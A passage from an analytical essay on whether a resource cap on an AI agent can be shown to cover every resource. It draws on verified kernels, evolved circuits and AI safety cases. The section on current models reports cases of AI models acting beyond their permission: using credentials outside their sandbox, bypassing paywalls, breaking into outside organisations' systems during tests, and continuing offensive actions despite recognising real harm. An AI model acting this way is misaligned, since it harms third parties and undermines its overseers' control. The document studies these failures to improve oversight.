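| Bandwidth | Amount of influence | It determines how much harm the gap can do |

A hidden channel is sometimes itself an unlisted resource. If two capped agents share a processor and can run their own code, a timing channel between them is an unlisted resource, because it lets them exchange data without using any of the messages their budgets count. But most unlisted resources, such as the free weather account, don't involve processors, so each pair in the table needs its own test.

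### Searches that used what their designers left out

Two experiments with electronic circuits suggest that even a blind search, with no cleverness or malice, can find a resource that its operator overlooked.

Adrian Thompson described one of them in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, using 100 cells of a chip that software can rewire. He used an evolutionary program instead of designing the circuit himself. The program started with 50 random layouts, tried each one on the real chip, made altered copies of the best ones, and repeated this for about 5,000 generations.

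The task was hard because the cells respond within nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, and Thompson gave the circuit no clock. The program still found a layout that separated the tones. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, so judging by the circuit diagram, they should have had no effect. But when Thompson held these cells at a fixed value, the circuit performed worse. He suggested that they influenced the other cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

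Designers of digital chips leave such effects out of their models, which is usually safe because a clock makes the rest of the circuit wait until each signal has settled. The clock therefore normally keeps circuits within the digital model. Thompson removed it to see what evolution would do without it, and the search went outside the model.

In *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. Their program connected transistors through electronic switches and rewarded output at the right frequency. Some of the circuits that scored well were radio receivers rather than oscillators. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers.

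Nobody had thought of radio waves as an input to the experiment. A simulation would not have produced the radio unless its programmers had included radio waves in the simulated laboratory. A proof about a resource cap has the same limitation, because its model has no accounts and so cannot represent an agent opening one.

These experiments became well known because they were surprising, so we can't infer from them how often a search exploits something its designers' model omits. Both searches also made a great many attempts, about 250,000 in Thompson's case, and each attempt was scored immediately. An agent at work rarely gets that many tries at one task, though it may have had them in training. Thompson's circuit was also fragile. It worked over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius to which the chip had been exposed during the search, but it worked less well on a different part of the same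 chip.

### Close substitutes

An operator who discovers the weather account could forbid new accounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that such patches tend to fail against a capable agent whose goal stays the same, a problem he called the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make people happy starts giving them heroin, and its designers forbid heroin. The AI will then likely choose the permitted drug that works most like heroin, which will probably be harmful for the same reasons.

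A rough calculation shows why search matters. Suppose there are 50 equally good ways to get some kind of outside help, and the operator's rules block each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The rules will stop an agent that picks one way at random 95 per cent of the time. An agent that keeps looking until it finds an open way fails only if the rules block all 50, which has probability

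$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

So the same rules stop the random agent 95 per cent of the time and the searching agent 8 per cent of the time.

Similarly, after Ge and colleagues divided the cache between programs, one program could still signal to another through its choice of kernel operation.

The argument is weaker when the agent has fewer alternatives. In noughts and crosses, a rule-maker can list every move, so blocking the bad ones works. The argument also assumes that a rule doesn't change what the agent wants. An employee who may not use the company card for private shopping doesn't usually use petty cash instead, because she understands what the rule is for. How far AI agents behave this way is an empirical question.

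In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein considered penalising an AI for any large effect on the world, however it came about, to avoid having to forbid harmful means one by one. The penalty depends on the difference between predictions for a world where somebody switches the AI on and a world where nobody does. These predictions cover a huge number of variables, most of them unrelated to the AI's task, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures on the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein compare expected values because almost any action will eventually change the weather unpredictably.

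Their idea is that a very large effect would spread until it shifted some of these variables. This is still a list, but it can register the consequences of using a resource that isn't on it. The list has to be long and varied, because an agent could otherwise choose effects that didn't shift any variable on it. Developers would also have to build an AI that tries to avoid the penalty, whereas the gate in the capped-agent example works on an agent with any goal.

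### What current models have done

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models acted in ways nobody intended on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one group of cases, Claude reached data that a site had restricted to visitors who had an access token or had paid a fee. A cap on dollars does not prevent this, because an agent that gets paid data without paying adds nothing to its recorded spending.

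Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Removing access excludes a whole class of resources without anyone having to list them, but an agent that works for customers often needs the web.

A second report from October concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The testers knew that the model had internet access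 but did not expect it to do so much with it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models also had an unexpected resource. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A valid proof that assumed an isolated network would not have applied to those tests.

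The confidentiality proof for seL4 assumes that every program is malicious and cooperates with the others. In the four incidents, however, Anthropic says each model worked alone, kept trying to solve its exercise and never hid what it had done, and some tried to stop. This behavior is closer to Thompson's evolutionary search than to spying. But confusion doesn't fully explain it. When the researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely.

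Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored from a later model, Mythos 5.1, and these too were aimed at finishing the user's task. The agent's motive does not affect the proof, because the theorem covers anything the agent might do. It matters a great deal to the operator, however, because an agent that only wants to finish its task may use an unlisted resource but has no reason to hide that it did.

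Anthropic has also measured how often its models use resources that lie outside their assigned environment. It put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives the results:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
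|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate for Mythos fell more than twelvefold, although the newer model is more capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. This counts against a simple version of the substitution argument, in which better agents always exploit more gaps. An agent's willingness to use a gap can evidently change independently of its ability to find one.

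There are two reasons not to lean on this too heavily. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. And 3.1 per cent is a low rate only for a single task. If an agent faced 100 scenarios like these, each with an independent 3.1 per cent chance, the probability that it would use an outside resource at least once would be

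$$1 - 0.969^{100} \approx 0.96$$

Ordinary work should offer fewer such openings than a sandbox that researchers have weakened on purpose, but some still occur by accident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. The company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach outside resources.

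### What makes a cap harder to prove complete

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) point out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary software is correct or incorrect relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, while AI systems operate in surroundings that their designers know only in part. This may be the most important difference between the two cases.

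A processor is large but bounded. Wistoff and colleagues had the complete design of one, so they could reset every bit of storage in its core, except those they chose to exempt, without needing to know which bits leaked. No complete design exists for the internet or for the people who might answer an agent's emails, and no operator can reset them.

Kernel developers don't know their machines completely either, since a processor's documented interface leaves out timing. But the manufacturer has the missing information, and a determined buyer might get it, whereas nobody has a complete description of an agent's surroundings. Those surroundings also keep changing, so a list of online services may be out of date within a day, while a chip's circuits stay the same for years.

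Russell and colleagues mention that one can avoid modelling the real environment by verifying that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. For a cap, this would mean proving that an agent never takes an action that it believes would break the limit. Such a proof would require looking inside the agent, and current proofs treat the language model as a black box because nobody can do that. Even with such a proof, an agent could still exceed the cap out of ignorance.

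A second difficulty is that the operator controls only one end of a resource. In seL4's proof, by contrast, the sender and receiver on a channel are both programs on the same machine. The researchers could therefore define a leak by what the receiver can observe, and the instruction set limits what a program can observe, except for time. With a resource, the agent is at one end, and at the other there may be a weather service, a hotel clerk or something nobody has considered.

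Unlike a cache, a person can even give the agent resources it didn't request. For example, a stranger might read something the agent has posted and send it the password to a paid database. In the model of the capped agent, $r$ changes only when the agent asks the gate for something. Here the agent asked for nothing, so the gate had nothing to check.

Some resources are also much vaguer than a cache line. Russell and colleagues describe an argument that AI systems with many different goals would tend to acquire resources along the way, because resources are useful for almost anything. The examples they give are information about the environment, safety from disruption and greater freedom of action. None of the published budgets for agents covers any of these. (They don't claim that every system will behave like this, and call for research into when acquiring resources is the best strategy.)

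### Influence has no agreed unit

Engineers measure every channel in bits per second, whether it uses a disk arm or a cache, so they can compare different kinds of channels and roughly add up those that run in parallel.

No comparable unit exists for what a resource lets an agent do. Dollars can measure things that are for sale, but a particular clerk's goodwill isn't for sale, and the market price of the free weather account is zero.

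The closest attempt in the research literature is probably *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It treats an agent's surroundings as a channel from the agent's actions to its later observations, and measures that channel's capacity in bits. This reflects how many different outcomes the agent can bring about, but not how much they matter. An agent that can switch ten lamps on and off independently has ten bits of empowerment, while one whose only power is to decide whether a company goes bankrupt has one bit. Calculating empowerment also requires a model of the surroundings, which the operator lacks.

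An operator could choose another measurable stand-in for influence, such as the number of people the agent contacts. Russell and colleagues illustrate the risk with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it can dump the same dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Likewise, an agent limited to 20 contacts might write to 20 newspaper editors, who can each reach many more people.

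Resources also combine in a way that channels generally don't. Suppose an agent has a free email account but no addresses. It can reach nobody. Another agent has a list of 5,000 addresses but no way to send email, so it can reach nobody either. An agent with both can reach 5,000 people. If $V$ is the number of people an agent can reach, then

$$V(\text{account}) + V(\text{addresses}) = 0, \qquad V(\text{account and addresses}) = 5{,}000$$

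The Orange Book's limits on individual channels were weak because sixty small channels can add up to a large one. The problem is worse with resources, because an operator could correctly find that each unlisted resource is worthless by itself and still be wrong about their combined value.

### What makes a cap easier to prove complete

Other differences make it easier to prove a cap complete. seL4's confidentiality policy rules out every forbidden flow, except through channels that the model omits. A cap permits a certain amount of each resource, so the older security rule it most resembles is the Orange Book's limit on covert-channel bandwidth. An operator who tolerates 100 dollars of spending can presumably also tolerate the agent using a minor unlisted resource, such as a weather forecast. The proof then has to show only that the list includes every resource that could make a serious difference,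 which is a weaker claim than that it includes every resource.

Hidden channels seldom offer this latitude, because a few bits can do a great deal of damage. Take a 64-bit encryption key and an attacker who can try a billion keys per second. Trying them all would take about 585 years. If 24 bits leak, 40 remain unknown, and the attacker needs at most

$$\frac{2^{40}}{10^9} \approx 1{,}100\ \text{seconds}$$

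or about 18 minutes. Most small resources are nothing like this. An agent that has 24 weather forecasts it shouldn't have is not appreciably closer to doing anything serious.

Passwords and other credentials are an exception. A password may be only a few dozen bits long and still give access to an account with a million dollars in it. The resource in this case is information, so the security engineer's worry about tiny leaks applies in full. This is a good reason for Anthropic's sandbox test to count credentials. The email example also shows that resources that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

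A cap may also limit resources that are not on its list. Suppose an agent can open accounts only with a service that charges 2 dollars for each one. The list doesn't mention accounts, but with 100 dollars the agent can open at most 50. In general, if every unit of an unlisted resource $u$ costs at least $k$ of a listed resource whose limit is $c$, then

$$u \le \frac{c}{k}$$

Timing channels had no such protection in seL4's proof. A program can affect the cache just by using its own memory, without any additional capability.

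The bound is useful only if $k$ is reasonably large. Signing up for a free account might take 3.6 seconds of processor time, or 0.001 processor-hours, so a cap of 1,000 processor-hours allows a million accounts. The bound also fails if any route to the resource uses less than $k$. The first account might let its holder create others without using more processor time, or somebody might give the agent an account. To use the inequality, an operator has to know that no such route exists. This is again a coverage assumption, but about routes instead of resources. It may be easier to defend in some settings, for instance where the agent has a single connection to the outside world and each use of it counts against the cap.

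Agents also tend to leave better evidence than hidden channels do. Lampson observed in 1973 that a leak generally leaves no sign, and a program that signals through the cache may only read its own memory. An agent that acts through a framework usually produces a transcript that people or other programs can later search for unlisted resources. An operator may still be able to undo what they find, for example by closing an account, whereas a leaked secret can't be taken back.

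Anthropic's search for the misconfigured tests shows how well this can work, and where it can go wrong. Anthropic says it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have had access. One of these contained a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

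No one could search for a kernel's timing leaks that way, because ordinary logs don't record the state of the cache. But the first scan failed for a familiar reason, which is that it started from an incomplete list of the tests that might have had internet access.

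## How can the claim that a resource list is complete be stated and checked?

The proof about the capped agent cannot establish that the list of resources is complete, because the induction works for any list, complete or not. Kernel developers also rely on assumptions they cannot prove. They handle these by writing them down, restricting the system so that fewer of them matter, covering whole categories with a rule, overestimating what they don't know, measuring what they can, and checking again when something changes. An operator could do the same for a resource cap, though with some drawbacks.

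### Writing the assumptions down

In 2009 Gerwin Klein, one of the researchers who verified seL4, wrote for readers outside his field that the proof's real effect was to "take 7,500 lines of C code out of the equation", so that anyone looking for a weakness has to look at the assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot, who quote this remark, compare proof with fuzzing, which tests software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing rules out a fault only if the software, when in use, never reaches a state that it did not reach in testing. They consider this vanishingly unlikely for any non-trivial program.

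A proof's assumptions fall into three kinds, depending on who can make them true. An operator can enforce an *environmental assumption*, for example by switching off interrupts. An *attack-model expectation* concerns what an attacker can do. A *domain hypothesis* concerns something nobody involved controls, such as whether memory chips work as specified. For the capped agent, "the agent has no company credit card" is an environmental assumption, "the agent cannot talk a clerk into revealing a password" is an attack-model expectation, and "the provider's usage reports are accurate" is a domain hypothesis.

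Expectations about attackers are the easiest to abuse, because researchers can make a proof work by assuming a weaker attacker. An operator could similarly ignore the free weather account by assuming the agent won't think of opening one.

A written list contains only the assumptions that somebody noticed. The 7,000-line model of 32-bit Arm processors makes an assumption that is easy to miss. Arm's manual leaves the results of some operations unknown, and a real chip may produce a different value each time, but the model uses one fixed value for all of them. Someone could therefore use the model to prove that an instruction always gives the same unknown result, which may be false of a real chip. Murray and van Oorschot think this discrepancy is probably harmless for the isolation property that the model's users proved. But finding it takes a very careful reading of the model, and few people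 outside certification laboratories have any incentive to read it that carefully.

### Restricting the system

An operator can sometimes remove an assumption by removing the feature it concerns. seL4's confidentiality theorem requires almost all interrupts to be disabled, so nobody has to assume that the disabled interrupts carry no information. Similarly, an agent without a browser or email cannot sign up for a weather service, so its operator has less reason to worry about it opening accounts.

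Murray and van Oorschot call such restrictions, and changes to the code, side effects of the proof. Ideally, a proof would require exactly the changes that stop real attacks. In practice, some required changes may only make the proof easier, while others that would stop an attack are missing because the model doesn't include that attack. A change can even create a weakness. The scheduler that seL4's developers introduced for the confidentiality proof closed storage channels but might have opened timing channels. Nobody knows how to measure how far the changes that a proof requires overlap with those that stop real attacks.

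One example is WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections. Two researchers added an extra message to the protocol and proved that version secure. The proven version has a slower connection, and the proof does not show whether the original was unsafe or just hard to analyse.

Restrictions also mean that a theorem can give no assurance about a system that violates just one of them. A system such as the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, which displays applications with different security levels on one screen, might need seL4 to isolate memory but not interrupts. The theorem as stated gives such a system no assurance unless interrupts are off. It may be possible to derive a suitable theorem from the existing proof, but nobody had done so when Murray and van Oorschot wrote in 2018. They expect a large proof to keep some of its value when one assumption fails, but they know of no way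 to measure how much.

How much of a resource cap's guarantee survives depends on which assumption fails. If the accuracy assumption fails because the gate underestimates prices by up to a sixth, an agent capped at 100 dollars can spend at most 120. Its limits on processor time and storage are unaffected, because the gate checks each number separately. But if the coverage assumption fails because the agent finds a way to pay without going through the gate, the proof gives no limit on spending.

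Restrictions can also make an agent much less useful. One hired to book travel can't do much without the web.

### Rules and overestimates

Where an operator can't remove a feature, a rule that applies to everything except named exceptions may cover more than a list of individual items. Microreset clears everything in the processor core except what engineers have exempted. An operator could similarly block all of an agent's outside connections except approved ones. If the operator forgets to approve a connection the agent needs, the work stops and somebody notices. The rule doesn't limit what the agent can obtain through an approved connection, so somebody still has to examine each one.

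Overestimating, as Khan's library does with the cost of calls, helps only with resources the operator already knows about, so the operator also has to look for resources missing from the list.

### How engineers check processor models

Proofs about machine code need a mathematical model of the processor, and the manuals are thousands of pages long. In *A Trustworthy Monadic Formalization of the ARMv7 Instruction Set Architecture*, Fox and Myreen describe a model so large that mistakes were hard to avoid or to find by reading. So they generated random instructions, ran them in the model and on Arm development boards, and compared the results.

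*sail-x86* (Ueyama and Shinagawa, 2026) did this for the processors in most PCs and servers. Its model covers 4,043 of the 4,218 instructions in Intel's manual. A language model translated the manual and wrote the tests, so the same misunderstanding could have appeared in both. Ueyama and Shinagawa therefore took the correct answers from real Intel and AMD chips. They tested arithmetic and logic instructions with 30 input patterns chosen to expose mistakes, such as 0, 1, −1 and the largest number that fits. An instruction with two inputs ran $30 \times 30 = 900$ times at each of four sizes.

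They also ran whole operating systems on the model, including Linux and Windows 95. This exposed errors in how the model handled memory translation, exceptions and privilege changes, which the tests of individual instructions had missed. Such errors can arise only when several mechanisms interact. An operator who tests an agent's tools one at a time could likewise miss what the tools provide together, as with the email account and the list of addresses.

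The comparison covers registers, flags, memory and exceptions, so it mainly tests accuracy. It can reveal an omission only if what was omitted affects one of these. Ueyama and Shinagawa acknowledge that their formal model leaves out floating-point arithmetic and machines with several processors.

### How engineers look for what a model omits

One way to find an omission is to compare a model with a larger one built by others. In 2012 Murray and colleagues warned that seL4's proof would not detect a processor register that the kernel never read and failed to clear. Within a month, according to Murray and van Oorschot, Anna Lyons found such a channel in the kernel on the platform for which it had been verified. The kernel did not clear the *exclusive monitor*, a small piece of processor state that helps programs coordinate their use of shared memory. The kernel never used this state, so its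 model omitted it.

Researchers then checked whether the kernel failed to clear anything else by proving a confidentiality property over Fox and Myreen's model, which describes far more of the processor. A manual search might have found the same state, but the proof increased confidence that they had overlooked nothing in the larger model. Anything missing from both models would still go unnoticed.

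For an agent, the larger model might be the documentation of each tool it can use. A travel site's documentation probably mentions that customers can open accounts, store cards and collect vouchers, even if the operator thought of the site only as a place to spend money. Such documentation doesn't cover informal resources, such as a hotel clerk's goodwill.

A model can also be tested against hardware, without building a larger model. Scam-V, described in *Validation of Abstract Side-Channel Models for Computer Architectures* (2020), generates small programs and pairs of starting states that an attacker should not be able to tell apart if the model is right. It runs each program from both states on a real processor and measures the side channel. If the measurements differ, the model has missed something, even if nobody yet knows what.

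Scam-V found a handful of such differences on Arm's Cortex-A53 processor. *Microarchitectural Leakage Templates and Their Application to Cache-Based Side Channels* (2022) calls the behaviour *previction*. The paper notes that previction is undocumented, its real cause is unknown, and it invalidates models of what an attacker can learn from the cache.

The capped agent's states before and after it opens the weather account are a similar pair, because $r$ is practically the same in both. A tester would notice the difference only by asking the agent for a forecast, not by comparing spending and stored files. Scam-V likewise can detect a leak only in the channel it measures.

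### Missing hazards in AI safety cases

Safety engineers make a similar coverage assumption. A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, for accepting a system as safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, and several AI companies now include it in their safety policies. A safety case normally starts from a list of hazards, which may be incomplete.

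Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why the traditional claim that engineers have analysed all hazards is hard to make about AI. Aircraft software has a detailed specification and stays the same after certification. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and a provider may update the model without telling the companies that use it. Lee and colleagues see the field moving "from completeness to adaptability", so that people trust an argument because it is regularly revised, not because it covered everything once. They recommend conditional claims, which specify the setting, the controls and the abilities that the argument assumes.

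Revision helps only after somebody has noticed a new hazard. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found this problem in a proposed argument about cyberattacks. Nobody can test an AI for kinds of attack that do not yet exist, so the argument relies on monitoring to detect them after release. But monitoring might miss them, and the risk from missing an unknown hazard is hard to estimate. They suggest putting more emphasis on a system's ability to withstand surprises. For a capped agent, that could include being able to cancel its accounts and passwords quickly.

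Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers should adopt more of the practices of safety engineers. Engineers record each hazard in a log, reduce the risk where they can, and document who accepted the remaining risk. They also collect evidence throughout a system's life, because the safety of an aircraft, for example, depends on decisions made during its design as well as on test results. These records make responsibility clear, but a log cannot contain a hazard that nobody has identified, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which hazards a log for advanced AI should include.

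Outside reviewers can look for entries missing from the list. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. One premise was that an AI would need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled humans. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review. They worked out their own routes to severe harm and searched for counterexamples to the premise.

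A search for counterexamples found two among ordinary software failures. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over 460 million dollars. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both failures involved privileged access and controls that failed, but no concealment. One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that harm can happen in only one way, but failing to find one, however many times, doesn't prove the claim.

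The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. In their view, tests of a model's behaviour cannot justify a high-stakes decision without other evidence, such as how the developer manages risk. They praised the company's argument as unusually explicit. They held it to the standard required for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether the company had used it to make one.

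*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies partly on whether they search for unknown risks. It looks for evidence of *open-ended red teaming*, in which testers try to find harms that nobody has named in advance. One framework scored zero because it described no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release. That framework's criteria for harms include an identifiable causal pathway and abilities that the company can measure, and an unnoticed hazard meets neither criterion. Agent budgets have a similar bias because they mostly count resources that software already meters.

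### A claim that the evidence can support

In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although seL4's website explained why the proofs do not prove such claims. Murray and van Oorschot point out that civil engineers also use mathematics, yet nobody describes a bridge's safety as "proved".

The corresponding overclaim for the capped agent would be:

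> The agent cannot exceed its resources.

This does not specify which resources, for how long or under what conditions. An operator could support a longer claim:

> From 1 to 31 March, using the twelve tools listed, the agent will spend at most 100 dollars of company money, use at most 1,000 processor-hours and hold at most 10 gigabytes at any time on the company's cloud account, provided that assumptions 1 to 7 and 9 hold. Two independent reviewers looked for other resources that could do serious harm. They found that the agent can open free accounts, and the operator has accepted this risk.

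The first part depends on the theorem and the named assumptions. The rest records a search and a decision, and does not guarantee that the reviewers found everything. Concluding that the agent can do only limited harm also requires assumptions 8 and 10.

| | Assumption | Kind | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate's program behaves like the model | Accuracy | A refinement proof, or tests |
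| 2 | The compiler and operating system run it correctly | Accuracy | Proofs about them, or their record of faults |
| 3 | The stored totals change only when the gate changes them | Accuracy | Rowhammer tests and memory-error logs |
| 4 | The gate never underestimates a cost | Accuracy | Past bills and a safety margin |
| 5 | The provider reports usage truthfully | Accuracy | Invoices and the operator's own measurements |
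| 6 | Every payment goes through the gate | Coverage | The bank's list of who can use the account |
| 7 | Every computing job and stored file counts towards the limits | Coverage | The cloud provider's inventory, and attempts to get around the gate |
| 8 | The tools provide no other resource that could do serious harm, apart from those accepted | Coverage | Independent reviews, open-ended red teaming and searches of transcripts |
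| 9 | Tools, prices and settings have not changed since the last check | Both | A dated record of versions |
| 10 | Limiting these three quantities limits what the operator cares about | Right property | The operator's written reasons |

The seL4 Foundation similarly says of its own list that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and that people have to check them by means other than proof.

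The dates in the claim matter because evidence can become outdated, as evidence about error correction on graphics cards did within a year. An agent's surroundings can change faster, for instance if the travel site starts giving new customers a 50-dollar credit. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument recommend that a safety case explain what observations would make it invalid. For this agent, these observations might include an unexplained item on a bank statement or a tool with a new function.

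### Ten assumptions at 99 per cent

Suppose that each of the ten assumptions is 99 per cent likely to hold, and that they are independent, so that learning that one has failed tells us nothing about the others. The probability that all ten hold is

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$$

or about 90 per cent. These figures are only illustrative. To be 99 per cent sure of all ten, the operator would need to be about 99.9 per cent sure of each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues did a similar calculation for a small part of the argument about cyberattacks. With seven components, 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each, which they considered extremely difficult to achieve.

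The assumptions are probably not independent, because one cause can undermine several of them. In the cyberattack argument, the same people, drawing on the same budget, may be responsible for detecting an attack, revising the safety case and switching the AI off. For the capped agent, the provider could change prices, how it counts usage and what a tool can do in a single update, which would affect assumptions 4, 5, 8 and 9 together.

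Without independence, the calculation gives a range. The chance that at least one assumption fails cannot be more than the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{all ten hold}) \ge 1 - 10 \times 0.01 = 0.90$$

This bound holds however the assumptions are related, although Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe it as another that requires independence. If the assumptions always failed together, all ten would hold 99 per cent of the time. Shared causes of failure can therefore raise this probability, but they also make several protections more likely to fail at once. If the person who drew up the list of resources also searches the transcripts, they may overlook the same resources again.

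A more serious problem is that the 99 per cent is hard to support with data. Khan's 160 trials without an overspend are among the best evidence available for any cap, but even if each trial had a 1.9 per cent chance of overspending, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no overspend in all 160. Nobody has a comparable set of trials for assumption 8. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities well without a lot of data.

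If the operator is 99 per cent sure of nine assumptions but only 60 per cent sure that no serious resource is missing, and they are independent, the total is

$$0.99^9 \times 0.6 \approx 0.55$$

Proving the other nine beyond all doubt would raise it only to 60 per cent.
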